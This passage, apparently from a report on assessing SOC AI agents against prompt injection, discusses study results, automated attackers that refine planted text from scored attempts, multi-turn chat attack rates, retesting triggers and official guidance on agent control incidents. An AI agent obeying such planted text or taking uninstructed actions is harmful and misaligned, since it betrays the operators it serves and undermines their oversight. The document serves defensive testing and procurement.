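PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four rows, but the sample is small. Two of those three differences are only one or two tasks. Even the largest, 19 against 11, would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two copies were equally weak and the samples independent. The results are therefore weak evidence that a larger collection makes the defence worse. They are stronger evidence that a larger collection doesn't necessarily make it better, which is the more useful point.

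PIPETTE's tool also collected the most attacks of the three, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and gave the best defence in every row. So a high count is not a bad sign in itself, but it doesn't measure how many techniques the testers covered. He and colleagues used a language model to estimate that coverage, and they have not checked its judgements against people's. They do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the gap.

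They also tested the complete system against automated attackers that made about 250 attempts at each task. One model wrote the planted text, another scored how close each attempt came to success, and the first used the scores to improve the next attempt. These attackers succeeded on between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model and the search method. They did best against GPT-OSS-20B (2025), hijacking four tasks after training, compared with 37 before. Four out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 24%.

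The 40 tasks were unusually hard to defend, because simple attacks had already broken all of them on the unprotected Qwen3-4B. But the attackers ran on a small, 4-billion-parameter model and had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE, so a better-equipped attacker might do better. None of the tasks involved security logs.

Patient attackers also exposed a difference between SecOPD and PIPETTE that a fixed set of attacks had missed. On Qwen3.6-27B, the fixed attacks succeeded 0.52% of the time against SecOPD and 0.48% against PIPETTE, so a buyer who saw only those results would have thought the two equally safe. On the 40 difficult tasks, the stronger of the two patient attackers succeeded in 30% against SecOPD and 5% against PIPETTE.

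Cisco's chat tests support the same conclusion. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time against GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, while attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 24.7% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 3.6% and 16.2%. Three of Amazon's models did worse against single messages than against conversations, so a buyer cannot estimate the conversation rate by multiplying the single-message rate by a fixed factor.

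Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests asking a vendor for three figures: the number of separate techniques in its tests, the success rate of an attacker who could try hundreds of times, and the share of normal tasks that the hardened agent completed. Cisco also recommends publishing a success rate for each attack strategy. A vendor that gives only one overall percentage may never have checked how well each strategy works.

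### When to test again

Test results apply only to the agent as it was when tested. Kim and colleagues list seven features that affect an agent's exposure: how far it can trust its input, the sensitivity of the data it can reach, who sets its workflow, the actions it can take, its tools, its memory and its user interface. Giving the agent more freedom in any of these generally creates more ways to attack it, even if the model stays the same.

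| Change | What may go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version or settings | Almost anything, including results that used to be good | The whole test |
| Standing instructions, or the wording of analysts' requests | Text that the agent used to ignore starts to work, as in Nakajima's test | Planted text and ordinary triage |
| A new tool or permission | Planted text can cause an action that was impossible before | Harmful actions, and calls that the gateway should refuse |
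| A new log source or a SIEM upgrade | Outsiders' text arrives in a field nobody has labelled | The marker test, then planted text in the new fields |
| Long-term memory switched on | Text from one alert affects later ones | Planted text in one session, with checks in later sessions |

A vendor may update a hosted model without the customer noticing. The contract can require notice and continued access to the old version until the customer has tested the new one. Running a small fixed set of attacks and ordinary alerts through the agent every night will also reveal large changes in its behavior.

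Cisco suggests that model providers hold back any release that does more than three percentage points worse on the most successful types of attack. A rule like this needs a large test. A rise from 5 to 8 successful attacks in 100 attempts could easily be chance, but a rise from 50 to 80 in 1,000 is unlikely to be.

A company should also retest on a schedule, because attackers' methods change even when the agent does not. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, similarly found in its agent-hijacking experiments that evaluations have to adapt to anticipate weaknesses nobody yet knows about.

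### Official and industry guidance

The guidance described here is advice and does not oblige a private company to test a SOC agent. Requirements come from elsewhere, such as incident-reporting laws or customer contracts. A buyer can make any of this advice binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract.

The joint guidance by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners is the most restrictive, recommending that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Summarising alerts arguably fits that description, and a strictly limited power to isolate staff laptops may, but the right to edit public DNS records does not. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* reports that the guidance also calls for testing and red-teaming throughout a system's life. The Australian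 Signals Directorate was more encouraging about defensive uses in July 2026, calling agents a potential "force multiplier". It still recommends regular red-teaming, and giving agents more autonomy only as confidence in the safeguards grows.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which co-wrote the joint guidance, warned in December 2025 that prompt injection, unlike database injection, may never be fully preventable. It advises limiting what a model can do when an injection succeeds. An auditor should therefore distrust any vendor that claims to have eliminated the problem, whatever its test results.

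The OWASP *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which a non-profit security community published the same month, lists risks, starting with goal hijacking and including tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and poisoned memory. It is useful for finding gaps in a test plan, but it sets no pass mark, so readers can infer little about how well an agent did from the claim that it was "tested against the OWASP Top 10".

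The latest US documents call AI "super intelligence", or SI, following an executive order of September 2026. On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. The practices apply less directly to a SOC than their title suggests. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an "SI control incident" occurs when an agent itself takes significant uninstructed actions. An action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an adversary directed it. A company that adopts this definition in its own procedures would exclude the hijackings described in sections 3 and 4.

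According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should have both people and AI systems attack their controls before deployment and their monitors as well, and should bring in independent evaluators. They should use AI attackers only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. For a SOC, that rules out running an attacking agent where it could reach the live EDR console.

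NIST followed on 27 October with ten principles for agents' identities. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* says they call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, permission rules kept separate from the agent's own decisions, and a record the agent cannot alter. These match the controls in sections 6 and 8. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and acknowledges current standards do not yet fully meet every principle. It still plans to publish a detailed practice guide and, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, a version of its incident-response guide adapted for AI.

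No official body has set a standard test for SOC agents. The Frontier Model Forum says that many agent security issues lack standard benchmarks and adversarial testing methods. For now, buyers have to judge the evidence behind each claim.

### Claims an operator should be able to support

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The tests used the agent we run | A dated list of the model version, settings, instructions, tools, permissions, filters and log sources that matches the live system |
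| We know where outsiders can write | Marker-test results for every source, newer than the latest source or SIEM upgrade |
| Planted text rarely changes the agent's findings | Paired runs with and without planted text in every labelled field, with separate counts of closed alerts, omitted attacks and false accusations |
| Planted text rarely causes harmful actions | A log of every harmful call the agent attempted, including those the gateway refused, with the number of attempts and the 95% upper bound |
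| The agent withstands a patient attacker | Results from testers who made hundreds of attempts per scenario and learned from each failure, broken down by technique |
| The agent still does its job | Missed attacks and false alarms on the company's own alerts with the same safeguards on, and the share of attacked runs in which it finished the work and ignored the attacker |
| A hijacked agent can do only limited damage | A list of what each credential allows, and failed attempts to exceed each limit using the agent's own identity |
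| People catch bad requests | The share of deliberately wrong requests that reviewers refused during ordinary shifts |
| We would notice a hijack | The time staff took to detect a planted hijack they did not know about |
| We can stop the agent at any hour | A timed night-time drill that revoked every credential and cancelled every waiting request |
| We can work without it and undo its changes | A shift run on playbooks and analysts alone, and a drill that reversed test changes and restored the agent's memory |
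| The results still apply | A list of every change since the test, with the date and result of each retest |
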